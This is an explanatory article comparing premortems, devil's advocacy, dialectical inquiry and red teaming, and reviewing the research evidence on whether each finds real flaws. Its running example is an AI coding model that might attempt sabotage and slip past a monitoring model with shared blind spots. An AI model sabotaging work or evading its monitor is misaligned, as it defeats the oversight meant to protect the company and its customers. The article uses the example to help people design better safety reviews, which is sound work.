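# Which structured critique methods find flaws in AI safety proposals

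## What are the four methods, and what would show that one works?

Structured critique methods are set procedures for finding flaws in a plan before anyone acts on it. Four of the best known are the premortem, which comes from project management; devil's advocacy, from the Catholic Church; dialectical inquiry, from corporate planning; and red teaming, from the military. All four are relevant to artificial intelligence (AI), where researchers and companies often rely on a written argument to decide whether a system is safe enough to build or release.

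A safety proposal is any document whose authors claim that a method, model or plan is safe enough. Some are alignment plans, in which researchers explain how they will get an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intended. Others are safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe for a stated use. A company's report on its own model's risks also counts.

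Suppose a company wants to let an AI model write and run code on its internal systems with nobody watching. It plans to have a second model read every action and alert an engineer to anything that looks like sabotage. The company asked employees to write 100 sabotage attempts, the monitor caught 97, and the company concludes that the arrangement is safe enough. This conclusion rests on an unstated assumption that a coding model attempting sabotage would try the sorts of tricks the employees thought of. If both models learned from the same data, the monitor may miss exactly the tricks the coding model would use. This is a hidden failure mode, meaning a way the proposal could fail that it does not mention.

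### Why authors miss their own flaws

Part of the trouble is that people who have spent months on a plan want it to work, so they examine it less critically. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) illustrates this optimism bias with the Sydney Opera House, which planners expected to take four years and cost 7 million Australian dollars. It took 14 years and cost 102 million.

Even authors with no such attachment share assumptions with their colleagues, and rereading the plan more carefully does not reveal an assumption that every reader holds. The UK Ministry of Defence calls one version of this mirroring, in which planners project their own thinking onto an adversary. In 1941, American officials knew that the Japanese government thought an attack on the United States was risky and doubted it could win a long war. They concluded that Japan would not attack. The authors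 in the coding example make the same mistake when they test their monitor only against sabotage that people like themselves would commit.

Some flaws go unmentioned even though somebody has already seen them. In *Performing a Project Premortem*, Klein (2007) gives reluctance to speak up as one reason so many projects fail, and describes a team building software for military air-campaign planners. One member said nothing during a long kickoff meeting. In a later premortem, he pointed out that an algorithm would not easily fit on the laptops used in the field, so users who needed quick results would wait hours. The developers had already built a shortcut that solved the problem, but had been reluctant to mention it. This is an anecdote told by the man who devised the exercise, but it shows that failing to notice a flaw and failing to mention it are different problems.

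### The premortem

In a premortem, a team assumes that its plan has failed and each member writes down why. Klein describes these steps:

1. The leader briefs the team on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the plan has failed spectacularly.
3. For a few minutes everyone writes down, alone, every reason they can think of for the failure, including the reasons they would normally keep back for fear of being impolitic.
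4. Each person reads out one reason, starting with the project manager, and the team keeps going round until the list is complete.
5. The project manager goes through the list afterwards, looking for ways to strengthen the plan.

*The Pre-Mortem*, a US National Weather Service handout based on an earlier book by Klein, adds timings. The whole exercise takes about an hour, including three minutes of writing. The team deals with the two or three most worrying items first, schedules another meeting for the rest, and reviews the list every three or four months to check whether any of the problems have begun to appear.

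In an ordinary risk meeting the leader asks what might go wrong, while in a premortem the leader asks what did go wrong. According to the National Weather Service, Klein's explanation is that people who worry about a plan still assume deep down that it will work, and so limit what they look for.

The UK Ministry of Defence recommends a longer version. The team first defines what failure would look like and names its immediate causes, typically between two and six. It then works backwards from each cause, asking at every step what led to it, until it reaches an action or decision in the plan itself. In the coding example, failure might be a sabotaged update that reaches customers because the monitor passed it. The monitor passed it because nobody had tested the monitor against that kind of trick, and nobody had done so because the authors chose to have colleagues write all the test attacks.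 The exercise stops there because the authors can change that decision.

### Devil's advocacy

Devil's advocacy means assigning someone to attack a plan, without requiring them to offer an alternative. Pope Sixtus V introduced the role in 1587 for an official who argued against candidates for sainthood. In the modern procedure, one person presents the plan and another examines it for inconsistencies, inaccuracies and irrelevancies, then either writes a report or confronts the proposer in front of the decision makers. According to the Open University's *Difference and challenge in teams*, the decision makers can then accept the plan, modify it or have it redeveloped. The UK Ministry of Defence advises choosing a team member who had little part in writing the plan, because arguing against one's own work is difficult.

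A devil's advocate is told to criticize a plan and need not believe the criticism. This is assigned dissent, as distinct from genuine dissent, where the critic believes the criticism. A plan's authors may well react differently to each.

The method can backfire. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that if a team treats the exercise as a formality, its members can come out more confident than before, because the plan now appears to have survived a test. Ellerman (2025), in *Devil's Advocacy Within Organisations*, adds that once an organisation has an official critic, everyone else may feel excused from criticising. He also describes the "domesticated" advocate, whose objections never challenge assumptions that are often part of the problem. Both sources suggest rotating the role. Ellerman recommends this partly to protect the critic, since a permanent advocate soon becomes known as a nay-sayer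 whom colleagues can ignore.

### Dialectical inquiry

In dialectical inquiry, people build a rival plan on opposite assumptions and debate the two. The method goes back to Mason's *A Dialectical Approach to Strategic Planning* (1969), which set two requirements for a good planning technique: it should expose the assumptions under a plan, and it should suggest better ones. Mason tried the approach on the strategic planning of a company called RMK Abrasives. The Open University gives a working procedure:

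1. The organisers form a proposal group, a counter-proposal group and a review group that includes the senior manager responsible.
2. The proposal group writes a plan and hands over a shortlist of the key assumptions beneath it.
3. The counter-proposal group finds a plausible opposite for each assumption, reinterprets the old data in that light, brings in new data, and writes a counter-plan.
4. The two groups present their plans and probe each other's weaknesses, while the review group listens for assumptions that nobody has mentioned. A facilitator ends the debate when the arguments start to repeat.
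5. Everyone pools the assumptions, discards the bad ones, and where possible devises simple tests to decide between those that conflict. The surviving assumptions become the basis of a new plan.

In the coding example, the proposal group would list the assumption that the monitor's blind spots differ from the coding model's. The rival group would assume that the two models share their blind spots. Monitoring would then be nearly worthless against the sabotage that matters most, so a sensible counter-plan would require human approval before the coding model could change anything important. The disagreement also suggests a test in which the coding model writes the sabotage attempts and researchers count how many the monitor misses.

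This is a lot of work, and it needs people who will argue a contrary position in full. Chanin and Simko (1991), in *The Boundaries Extended*, doubted that companies could find such people. They proposed a variant in which each group argues for the other group's plan, hoping this would make the arguments less parochial.

### Red teaming

The term "red teaming" causes confusion because it has both a broad and a narrow meaning. The UK Ministry of Defence uses it for almost any structured criticism, including devil's advocacy and the premortem. In the narrow sense, which is the useful one for comparing methods, a separate group tries to defeat a plan or system as an adversary would. The ministry calls a team that takes the adversary's point of view a "red cell".

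A red team starts with a sponsor, who sets the question and scope, gives the team the authority it needs, and has to be ready to act on the answer. The UK Ministry of Defence recommends a team of four to eight people, ideally six, and favours a mix of subject experts and good analytical thinkers who do not know the field. The leader chooses the techniques, makes sure the team can get the information it needs, and checks the quality of the work. The team then attacks the plan and reports to the sponsor in writing, in a briefing, or both. The planners usually see the findings too.

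In the coding example, the red team could set up the coding model to attempt sabotage and see what got past the monitor, without having to debate whether any could.

The drawbacks are mostly social and financial. Planners may resent the outsiders or dismiss them as not expert enough, and an unscrupulous sponsor can use a red team for what the ministry calls "hatchet jobs". Setting up a team also takes time and staff.

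### The methods side by side

| Method | Who criticises | Does the critic believe the criticism? | Is a rival plan required? | Tested or only argued? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premortem | Every member of the planning team | Usually: the failure is imaginary, but members supply their own reasons | No | Argued |
| Devil's advocacy | One assigned person, preferably not close to the plan | Not necessarily | No | Argued |
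| Dialectical inquiry | A rival group, in front of a review group | Not necessarily | Yes, on opposite assumptions | Mostly argued, with simple tests where possible |
| Red teaming | A separate group | Often, though a successful attack counts either way | No | Tested if there is a system to attack, otherwise argued |

These methods overlap in practice. A Macmillan textbook, for instance, treats dialectical inquiry as an extension of devil's advocacy in which the critics also propose a counter-solution.

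The last column probably matters most for AI. When a critic only argues, someone still has to judge the argument, and that person may share the assumptions behind the proposal. A working attack is much harder to dismiss. But many alignment plans concern models that do not exist yet, so a red team reviewing such a plan has little or nothing to attack and must also rely on argument.

### What studies measure

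Studies of these methods treat very different kinds of result as evidence that a method works. The weakest is the number of reasons people produce. Klein supports the premortem by citing a 1989 experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington. That experiment counted reasons but, as Collins points out in *The premortem*, did not assess their quality. A team that lists thirty problems instead of twenty may have added ten worthless ones.

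A change in confidence is slightly better evidence, because confidence directly affects decisions. Collins describes a 2010 study in which Veinott and colleagues had 178 university students assess a plan for an H1N1 flu lockdown and compared how much different exercises changed their confidence in it. But confidence should fall only when the plan is bad. An exercise that lowered everyone's confidence in every plan by the same amount would do well on this measure without finding any flaws.

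Some researchers have judges rate the output. In *How to catch a black swan*, Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016) gave teams of programme managers and engineers a plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. A panel of senior faculty then scored each risk the teams listed for creativity and plausibility. This filters out padding, but judges have assumptions too, and a real flaw that sounds far-fetched will lose marks for plausibility.

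Finding flaws known to be real is stronger evidence that a method works. The torpedo scenario came from a historical case, so the panel could check which teams had named the rare, damaging problems that actually occurred, a check that depends little on the panel's taste. But the historical record covers only the ways one project went wrong, and a risk missing from it may still have been real. Researchers can get similar evidence by planting errors, called seeded flaws, in a document, because they know exactly how many they planted.

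The strongest evidence that a method works would be better decisions. Chanin and Shapiro (1982), in *Comparison of Problem-Solving Technologies*, had 51 student teams run competing firms in a computer business game for twelve simulated quarters and compared their profits and returns on investment. Weaker measures are easy to mistake for such outcomes. Chanin and Simko criticised earlier work for relying on judges and called for measured outcomes, but in their own experiments they compared how much teams spent on plant and on research and development. A bigger budget shows that a team made a different decision, but judging whether it was a better one requires knowing what happened next.

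The evidence at the top of this ranking is mostly unavailable for AI safety. A business game produces a profit figure every quarter, but an unsafe arrangement can run for a long time without an accident, and a good one can still have an accident through bad luck. The best measure most teams can hope for is therefore matches with known flaws, and few organisations have measured even that. US intelligence agencies strongly promote structured techniques of this kind, but RAND, the American research organisation, found that the agencies had made little effort to assess whether the techniques improve analysis.

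### From noticing a flaw to fixing it

This comparison uses three terms. Recall is the share of the real flaws that a review finds. A false alarm is a reported flaw that turns out not to be one. Uptake is whether finding a flaw changes the proposal or the decision. A reviewer can raise recall by reporting everything that looks faintly suspicious, but this produces many false alarms, so neither figure means much without the other. Recall is also hard to measure outside an experiment, because nobody has a complete list of the real flaws.

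High recall does not make a proposal safer unless somebody acts on the findings. A flaw gets fixed only if someone notices it, says so, persuades the people in charge that it is real, and sees them repair it:

P(fixed) = P(noticed) × P(voiced if noticed) × P(accepted if voiced) × P(repaired if accepted)

"Repaired" can include dropping the plan. Each factor is a share of the flaws that got through the previous step. With invented but unremarkable values of 0.6 for noticing, 0.8 for voicing, 0.5 for acceptance and 0.7 for repair, the product is 0.168. Out of 100 real flaws, reviewers notice 60 and mention 48, and the authors accept 24 and repair about 17. The review's recall is 48 per cent, because flaws that reviewers notice but don't mention are not counted. Uptake, the share of mentioned flaws that get repaired, is 35 per cent.

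Five in six flaws survive in that example, even though no step looks disastrous. If reviewers noticed every flaw and nothing else changed, the result would rise to 0.28, whereas if the authors accepted every real flaw that reviewers raised, it would rise to about 0.34. Improving one step can also make another worse. Suppose a more aggressive review raises noticing to 0.8 but gives the authors so many false alarms that acceptance drops to 0.3. The result then falls to about 0.13, even though reviewers notice more flaws.

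The premortem is meant to strengthen noticing and voicing. Declaring that the plan has failed should bring more causes to mind, and having everyone write down causes and read them aloud should bring out what people already knew. Klein also expects it to make overinvested authors less attached to the plan, which would help acceptance. Devil's advocacy mainly targets voicing. Ellerman compares the advocate to a lightning rod because the advocate collects objections from colleagues too prudent or too vulnerable to raise them alone. This method could weaken acceptance, because authors can dismiss the critic as only doing a job.

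Dialectical inquiry is meant to improve noticing by forcing assumptions into the open. It is also meant to improve acceptance, because the senior manager hears the whole debate, and repair, because the exercise ends with a new plan. Red teaming is meant to improve noticing, because its members do not share the authors' assumptions, and voicing, because they have no stake in the plan. A successful attack should improve acceptance as well. Repair gets the least help, because a devil's advocate can stop after raising an objection and a red team can stop after a successful attack. What happens next depends on whether the sponsor and the authors are willing to change the plan.

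## Do premortems find real problems, or only lower confidence?

In several experiments, premortems lowered people's confidence in a plan. Most of the evidence that they also find real problems comes from one experiment, in which teams of managers and engineers looked for risks in a torpedo upgrade. A trial with army cadets adds some support, while a set of studies on personal predictions and goals gives reasons for doubt. Advocates rarely mention this evidence and tend to cite a 30 per cent improvement, a figure that predates the premortem.

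### How a count of reasons became a claim about accuracy

Collins reports that in a 1989 experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30 per cent more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen.

When the leader of a premortem announces that the plan has failed, the team has to treat the failure as both past and certain. Klein stresses the past, and describes the idea behind the premortem as "imagining that an event has already occurred", but the certainty is more likely to cause the premortem's effect. Veinott and colleagues, who ran the flu-lockdown experiment, gave the certainty of failure as one reason for their results. Five hindsight experiments from the 1970s are also indirect evidence against the past tense as the cause, because moving a possible outcome into the past didn't change how likely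 people thought it was. If certainty is the cause, a leader could probably get the same effect by asking the team to suppose that the plan will definitely fail.

Klein's 2007 article changed the meaning of the figure. He wrote that prospective hindsight "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%", but the 1989 experimenters only counted the reasons and did not check whether they were correct.

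Suppose a team would normally list 20 reasons for failure, of which 6 are real flaws. A 30 per cent increase gives 26 reasons. If the extra reasons are as likely to be real flaws as the rest, the team now has about 8 real flaws. If none of them are, it still has 6, and its false alarms have risen from 14 to 20. Klein's wording is accurate only in the first case, but the 1989 result is consistent with both.

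Other writers have since moved the claim further from what the experiment found. *A Brief Guide to Designing and Evaluating Human-Centered Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) leaves out "correctly" but still describes a greater ability to identify reasons. *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow*, a health study, describes the gain as greater accuracy in identifying future outcomes, which is a claim about forecasting. The Alliance for Decision Education turns the increase into a probability, telling readers that they have "a 30% chance of correctly identifying future outcomes" when they imagine that an event has already occurred. A textbook chapter, *Perform a Project “Premortem” to Fix Problems Before They Happen*, credits the gain to imagining what could go wrong, which is close to the condition that produced fewer reasons.

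### What happens to confidence

Veinott and colleagues compared five conditions, including a premortem, listing pros and cons, listing only cons, and critiquing the plan. According to Collins, students' confidence fell about twice as far after a premortem as after either kind of list. The students then thought of solutions, and their confidence rose again, most among those who had done the premortem.

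That rebound was justified if the students' solutions repaired the plan, but confidence ratings can't show whether they did. People can also reassure themselves by writing down a weak remedy for an alarming problem. Suppose the company that wants a second AI model to monitor its coding model runs a premortem. Someone writes that the monitor missed an unfamiliar kind of sabotage, and the team answers, "We will train the monitor on more examples." The team's confidence recovers, even though the two models may still share blind spots.

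A later experiment tested whether imagining failure in particular matters. In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott gave 53 students a university's plan for dealing with a possible security breach, which required everyone to change their email password within five days or lose network access. Some students imagined that the plan had failed completely, some that it had succeeded completely, and a control group did an unrelated task. Confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell more in the premortem group than in the other two (d = 0.81, a large effect by the usual standards of psychology). The study measured confidence and how well students thought they understood the plan, not the quality of their ideas, so its results don't support the paper's conclusion that a small change in procedure led to better idea generation.

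A second experiment, with 43 students, tested the prediction that groups would lose more confidence than individuals working alone. It found no significant difference, but with so few people it could easily have missed a modest benefit from working in a group.

The number of reasons people are asked to give might matter too. Sanna and Schwarz (2004), in *Integrating Temporal Biases*, asked students to list either 3 or 12 thoughts about success or failure, some of them before a real exam. The students' biases depended on both what they thought about and how easily the thoughts came to mind. A person who struggles to think of a twelfth reason for failure may therefore take the difficulty as a sign that failure is unlikely. This would be a problem for premortems, where the leader asks for every reason anyone can think of. The finding is uncertain, though, because Munnich, Ortega and colleagues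 (2018), in *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy*, failed to reproduce the claim that students become less overconfident by listing reasons they might do poorly in an exam.

### The torpedo experiment

Gallop and colleagues came closest to testing whether premortems find real problems. They recruited 101 experienced programme managers and engineers, randomly assigned them to teams of four to six, and trained each team in either the premortem or brainstorming. Every team then had 45 minutes to identify risks in the same plan and recommend changes to it. The plan was to add a proximity fuse, which sets off the explosive when the target is close enough, to a torpedo that exploded only on contact.

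The faculty panel scored the results blind. It rated the risks for creativity and plausibility, and the recommended changes for creativity and usefulness. An item counted as "quality" only if it scored above 70 on both of its scales.

The panel also compared the lists with what had gone wrong in the real project the scenario was based on. That project had run into "black swans" (damaging events that are very hard to predict) that its planners had missed.

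According to Collins, premortem teams produced significantly more quality risks, recommended more effective changes, and were better at naming the black swans. That last result is the best evidence that premortems can reveal hidden failure modes, because the flaws were real and experienced planners had overlooked them.

The size of the advantage is much less clear. Collins gives no effect sizes, and neither does the abstract of Gallop's dissertation on the experiment. According to the abstract, the premortem was superior "in three of the hypothesis tests", which fits the three advantages that Collins lists. The phrase also implies that the premortem was not superior in every test, but the abstract doesn't identify the others. The experiment measured more than three outcomes. Observers counted how often team members raised a new risk, built on someone else's idea, offered a different perspective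 or criticised an idea, and participants rated the collaboration and the technique in a survey.

The effective sample for these results is also smaller than 101 participants, because teams wrote the lists. Each team had four to six people, so there were between 17 and 25 teams, or roughly ten for each technique. With so few teams, only a large difference is likely to reach statistical significance, and one that does will often overstate the true effect.

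The experiment also doesn't show which part of the premortem helped. In Klein's version, people write alone before anyone speaks, whereas in ordinary brainstorming they call out ideas as a group. Keysor and colleagues cite a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, in which brainstorming groups came up with fewer unique ideas than people working alone. Some of the premortem's advantage may therefore come from having people write alone first. To test this, researchers would need to have every team write alone, but tell only half of the teams that the plan had failed. Gallop and colleagues instead thought the premortem helps by drawing out different perspectives and counteracting "deliberate ignorance", in which people avoid facts they would rather not know.

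The experiment's biggest limitation for reviewing safety proposals is that the participants were assessing somebody else's plan. They had not spent months on the torpedo upgrade, and their careers did not depend on it. The results support having experienced outsiders do a premortem on a plan. They provide much less evidence about whether people can do the same for their own work, which is how most teams use the exercise.

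### Cadets and worst cases

Researchers at Michigan Technological University studied what people did with their plans. They put 52 Army cadets, working in teams, through six field exercises that required planning under time pressure. Each team used a short premortem in half of the exercises and its usual way of checking plans in the other half.

With the premortem, the cadets committed fewer fouls and were less prone to fixation (getting stuck on one approach), and neither planning nor execution took longer. *Premortem light*, a talk about the technique, adds that the teams' plans were better.

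This is strong evidence in that it measured actual mistakes. Comparing each team with itself also rules out differences in ability between teams as an explanation. But the cadets knew when they were using a new technique, and novelty alone can make people try harder. The exercises also had short time horizons, so the flaws in a bad plan soon became apparent, which may not happen with an unsafe AI arrangement.

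Researchers at the same university then compared the premortem with a worst-case exercise. This is a harder test than comparing it with brainstorming or an unrelated task, because both groups are looking for problems. In one experiment, 72 people evaluated their own group's plan for an engineering task, and the two methods did not differ significantly in the number of reasons or solutions they produced. In the next experiment, 82 people evaluated a complex and unfamiliar plan, and the premortem produced more reasons than the worst-case exercise.

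In both experiments, the two methods led people to different kinds of reasons, so a team with enough time might find a wider range of reasons by using both. The experiments don't show whether either method led people to more of the real flaws, because the researchers compared the number and type of reasons and had no list of real flaws to check them against.

### Blaming the weather

Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2021), in *Problems with Premortems*, suspected that an exercise meant to correct one bias might worsen another. They ran three studies and a pilot with 2,345 people in total. In the first study, 937 people predicted the results of the American professional basketball playoffs. In the other two, 708 people made predictions about fantasy football and 615 set themselves a health goal. In the pilot, 85 people tried to solve anagrams.

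After making a prediction or setting a goal, some participants imagined that they had done badly and listed at least two reasons why. Comparison groups imagined doing well, imagined an outcome without being told whether it was good or bad, or did no exercise. Everyone could then try to improve their result, for example by researching the question or revising their prediction.

The premortem lowered confidence, most clearly when compared with imagining success. People who did one also blamed their imagined failure more on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, and less on their own skill or effort. They were no more likely than anyone else to take action.

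If this happens to teams, it undermines much of the case for premortems, because people who decide that a failure would be bad luck have little reason to change the plan. The exercise could lead people to notice and mention more without improving uptake.

However, part of the effect may come from the tasks. A basketball fan cannot influence the playoffs, and an injury to a star player is a good explanation for a wrong prediction. Working in a team also offers some protection, because members can point out weaknesses in each other's work, as one did in Klein's story about the air-campaign software. Most teams also have a manager whose job includes acting on the list, whereas Gandhi and colleagues' participants had no one else to prompt them.

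A team can collectively blame outsiders for the imagined failure. Klein describes a premortem on a billion-dollar environmental project at a very large company. One executive attributed the failure to interest waning when the chief executive retired, and another blamed a government agency for revising its policies. Both warnings may have been shrewd, but neither identifies a mistake in the plan. In a different premortem, a senior executive pointed out that the team had left too little time to prepare a business case before a corporate review, and the project manager quickly changed the schedule.

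An AI company's premortem could go wrong in the same way. "A competitor's release forced us to deploy early" is a believable reason for failure, but it does not identify the weakness in the monitor. In the UK Ministry of Defence's version of the exercise, the team traces each cause back to a decision in the plan. This looks like a sensible remedy, but Gandhi and colleagues did not test it.

These studies give good reason to doubt premortems that people do alone on their own goals. They are only a reason for caution about team premortems, because no participants reviewed a shared plan.

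### Eight years at a nuclear site

The largest field record comes from the Savannah River Site, a US Department of Energy nuclear complex in South Carolina. The Energy Facility Contractors Group's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* (2017) reviews 39 premortems from almost eight years of projects.

The exercise there is more thorough than Klein's. A team may invite a "wild card", an experienced person with no direct connection to the project. The facilitator describes a failure so bad that former colleagues would avoid eye contact in the street, and participants then write in silence for up to 20 minutes. After everyone has read out their risks, the whole team works out how to handle each one.

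The 39 sessions produced 1,232 risks, an average of 32 each. The shortest list had 11 and the longest 60. A session took about three hours.

EFCOG also counted the risks that reached the projects' official risk registers, the lists managers use to track what might go wrong. Of the 425 risks listed, 313 (74 per cent) came from premortems. The other 112 came from later reviews in which teams went through the project activity by activity, often with checklists. EFCOG concluded that the premortem identifies "the vast majority of risks" and recommended it across the department's sites.

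The 74 per cent figure does not measure recall. The teams always ran the premortem first, when none of the obvious risks had been listed yet. If they had started with the activity-by-activity review, that review might have produced three quarters of the register. EFCOG claims that other methods produce only a fraction as many risks, but the report contains no comparison group. The register also lists what people worried about rather than what went wrong.

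The risks that teams missed in the premortems had much the same mix of severity as the ones they found, which suggests that about a quarter of the serious risks in the registers turned up only later. EFCOG attributes the later finds to teams knowing more by then, or to the checklists.

The registers are also evidence that engineers reviewing a real project did not put all the blame on outside events. Only 6 per cent of the premortem risks in them fell under "force majeure", the category for events beyond anyone's control. Outside causes were probably more common than that, because some of the other risks will have had them too, and managers may have dropped the worst excuses before they reached the register.

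EFCOG could have learned much more from the same eight years of completed projects by comparing each early premortem list with the problems that followed. Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) made a similar comparison in medicine in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*. They applied two methods for predicting hazards to a clinic for patients on blood-thinning drugs and compared the results with risks identified by looking back.

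### Reports from people who use them

Other field reports are more enthusiastic but contain less data. Miller and Rosenblum (2017) recommend premortems for national security strategy in a piece for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. Miller led an outside red team that reviewed military concepts for the Pentagon from 2002 to 2007. They write that in a couple of dozen reviews, the team and its sponsors "never failed to learn something new" from a premortem. This is encouraging, but the standard is easy to meet, because experienced outsiders who spend an hour discussing a plan will nearly always teach somebody something.

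Miller and Rosenblum are more useful on what can go wrong with premortems. News of a premortem may leak to the press or to Congress and weaken support for the strategy. Participants may also use the exercise to water down a plan or to delay it while they try to remove every risk. Miller and Rosenblum therefore held their premortems quietly, in a trusted group, and kept no written record. This probably made people more candid, but without a record nobody can check whether the problems they raised were real.

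McDermott (2023), of the American research organisation MITRE, describes a demonstration of why people might need premortems. At a premortem class in 2022, Klein gave the audience time to read the workshop agenda and asked for questions or comments, but nobody spoke. McDermott had noticed some oddities in the order of events but kept quiet, assuming Klein had a reason for them.

McDermott also recalls feeling pressure, in a premortem about twenty years earlier, to say something insightful to show that she belonged in the room. That pressure probably explains both the main strength and the main weakness of premortems. When people can look clever by finding a problem, they stop hiding their doubts, but they may also invent some.

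### Research since 2022

Nobody seems to have published an attempt to repeat the torpedo experiment, and recent researchers have mostly used premortems without testing them. In the tobacco study that misquoted the 30 per cent figure, clinic staff imagined that a new procedure for helping patients quit smoking had failed, and wrote down why. The researchers used the exercise to gather opinions and did not compare it with another method. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) includes a premortem among its prompts for AI models.

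The case that premortems find real flaws still depends heavily on one experiment published in 2016. The closest recent experiment on people, *Tackling upcoming projects* (2023), tested "event previews", in which a team discusses a future project and the outcome it wants. Event previews start from success rather than failure, so the study does not replicate the 2016 experiment.

### How strong is the evidence overall?

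The evidence is strongest for the least important outcomes. Premortems lower confidence and sometimes produce longer lists of reasons than other exercises do. One good experiment, with about twenty teams, examined the quality of those reasons and whether they matched problems that really occurred. The evidence on better performance comes from the cadet study. No study has shown that a premortem helps people find flaws in a safety proposal or makes them less likely to approve a bad one.

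That is still a reasonable case for an exercise that takes a team about an hour. The case is strongest when someone has a doubt they haven't mentioned. If one engineer at the AI company suspects that the monitor and the coding model share blind spots, a premortem gives that engineer an easy way to say so. If nobody suspects it, the torpedo experiment gives some reason to hope that imagining failure will bring the idea to mind. But the people who spotted those black swans had not written the plan, so the company would do well to invite some engineers who did not work on the monitor.

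## Is it better to attack a plan or to argue for a rival one?

Dialectical inquiry takes more work than devil's advocacy because the critics have to produce a rival plan, and more than fifty years of research have not shown that the extra work is worth doing. Neither method has consistently beaten the other, but in several experiments judges rated the decisions of groups that used either one above those of groups that simply talked until they agreed.

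### Mason's divided executives

At RMK Abrasives, the company in *A Dialectical Approach to Strategic Planning*, two groups of senior executives already held almost completely opposite views on how to run the business, so Mason didn't have to invent a rival plan. The two plans rested on different assumptions, and the executives had to decide before anyone could test those assumptions.

*An empirical investigation of dialectical inquiry in group problem-solving technologies* (Simko, 1992) describes how Mason presented both sides of the debate himself. He showed that every figure in the ordinary operating data, such as profit and return on investment, could support either plan. The executives had thought they were arguing about the figures, but they were arguing about the assumptions they used to interpret them. After watching the debate, they worked out a new plan.

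In the coding example, supporters of the monitor and supporters of human approval could agree that the monitor caught 97 of 100 attacks and still disagree about what that proves. Testing another hundred attacks written by employees wouldn't resolve the disagreement, because both sides could explain the result.

Mason's colleague Mitroff later worked with Emshoff on a version in which participants also rate how important each assumption is and how certain they are of it. This helps them focus the debate on assumptions that matter a lot and might be wrong.

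None of this shows that dialectical inquiry improves plans. Cosier, Ruble and Aplin (1978), in *An Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Dialectical Inquiry Systems*, pointed out that people in the field studies generally liked the method, but that nobody had shown it improved performance or made plans more effective. Mason had no second company to compare with RMK, and any well-run meeting might have helped two factions that had not been addressing each other's arguments.

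### Cosier's objection

Cosier suspected that only the criticism was useful, not the rival plan. If a critic shows that an assumption is doubtful, the planners can reconsider it without seeing a complete plan built on its opposite. A rival plan could even do harm, because planners may simply choose between the two plans. Schwenk and Cosier argued that a critique instead encourages planners to go back to the evidence and form their own assumptions.

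To test the idea, Cosier and his colleagues gave people prepared documents and compared their decisions. In one experiment, 108 business students managed a simulated shop that sold two products, making eight rounds of decisions about prices, product mix, advertising and promotions. After the second round, some students received an expert's plan, some a plan and a critique of it, some a plan and a counterplan, and the rest no advice. Simko reports that students with the critique made more profit than students with the counterplan or the expert's plan alone in all three simulated markets. They also made more than students without advice in two of the three.

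Cosier and Aplin (1980) got a similar result from professionals. They mailed a case to 32 planners at the United Way of America, a charity, and each wrote a report alone. Judges generally gave lower ratings to reports from the dialectical inquiry condition, and thought that planners in the devil's advocacy condition had taken a more appropriate degree of risk. But each of the four conditions had only about eight planners.

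The best support for Cosier comes from an experiment that Schwenk published in 1982. Business students had to predict a company's price/earnings ratio (its share price divided by its earnings per share) from three other financial ratios. Schwenk gave them different combinations of advice:

| | Without a counterplan | With a counterplan |
|---|---|---|
| **Without a critique** | Expert's plan only: worse predictions | Labelled "dialectical inquiry": worse predictions |
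| **With a critique** | Labelled "devil's advocacy": better predictions | Both kinds of opposition: better predictions |

Students who received a critique did better whether or not they also received a counterplan. That is what Cosier's objection predicts.

But Mason's supporters were unimpressed because, as the table shows, students in the "dialectical inquiry" condition read two proposals that nobody criticised. At RMK, Mason had used a structured debate to expose the contradictions between the plans. Chanin and Shapiro complained that Cosier and Schwenk had left the criticism out of dialectical inquiry, and that Schwenk had merely reinvented the existing method by putting it back. The experiment shows only that reading a critique helps more than reading a counterplan, not that devil's advocacy beats dialectical inquiry.

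Mitroff also objected to the tasks. He and Mason meant their method for ill-structured problems, where people disagree about what the problem is as well as how to solve it, and predicting one ratio from three others is not such a problem. Mitroff thought that people discovered new options through heated debate, and that the debaters had to have an interest in the outcome. Cosier replied by asking where medicine would be if doctors had dismissed every study that did not involve "real" subjects in "real" settings. Cosier was right that executives' enthusiasm could not settle the question, but his experiments mostly tested what people do after reading a document.

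Even as tests of reading, the experiments may have been affected by the order in which people received the material. Schweiger and Finger (1984) found signs of such an effect, so some of the apparent difference between a critique and a counterplan may come from what people read first.

In another of Cosier's experiments, 84 MBA students made a series of predictions using advice that either conflicted or mostly agreed. They considered the conflicting advice more helpful, but it did not make their predictions significantly more accurate, so participants' opinions may be a poor guide to whether a method works.

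### Groups that argue for themselves

In later experiments, people produced the opposition themselves. In the best known, Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) had groups of MBA students analyse a business case. They assigned each group to dialectical inquiry, devil's advocacy or consensus, in which members discuss the problem until they agree. In Schweiger's version of dialectical inquiry, part of the group receives a plan with its supporting assumptions and has to negate those assumptions and build a counterplan. Management academics then rated the quality of each group's final recommendations and the assumptions behind them.

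Dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy both led to better recommendations and assumptions than consensus did. Dialectical inquiry also produced better assumptions than devil's advocacy did. Mason would have expected this, since a group has to identify a plan's assumptions before it can build a plan on their opposites.

*The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989) used the same design to compare each group's work with that of its individual members. With either method of arguing, groups made better recommendations than their best member, and groups that used dialectical inquiry also produced better assumptions. Consensus groups were not significantly better than even their average member. The arguing therefore seems to have produced ideas that no member had alone, instead of just giving the cleverest member more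 chance to be heard.

Dialectical inquiry lost its advantage on assumptions in a later study. *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) repeated the comparison with fast-rising middle managers who worked on strategic planning. Dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy again led to better decisions than consensus, but did not differ from each other. As the managers gained experience with any of the three approaches, they made better decisions, questioned their own assumptions more and took less time.

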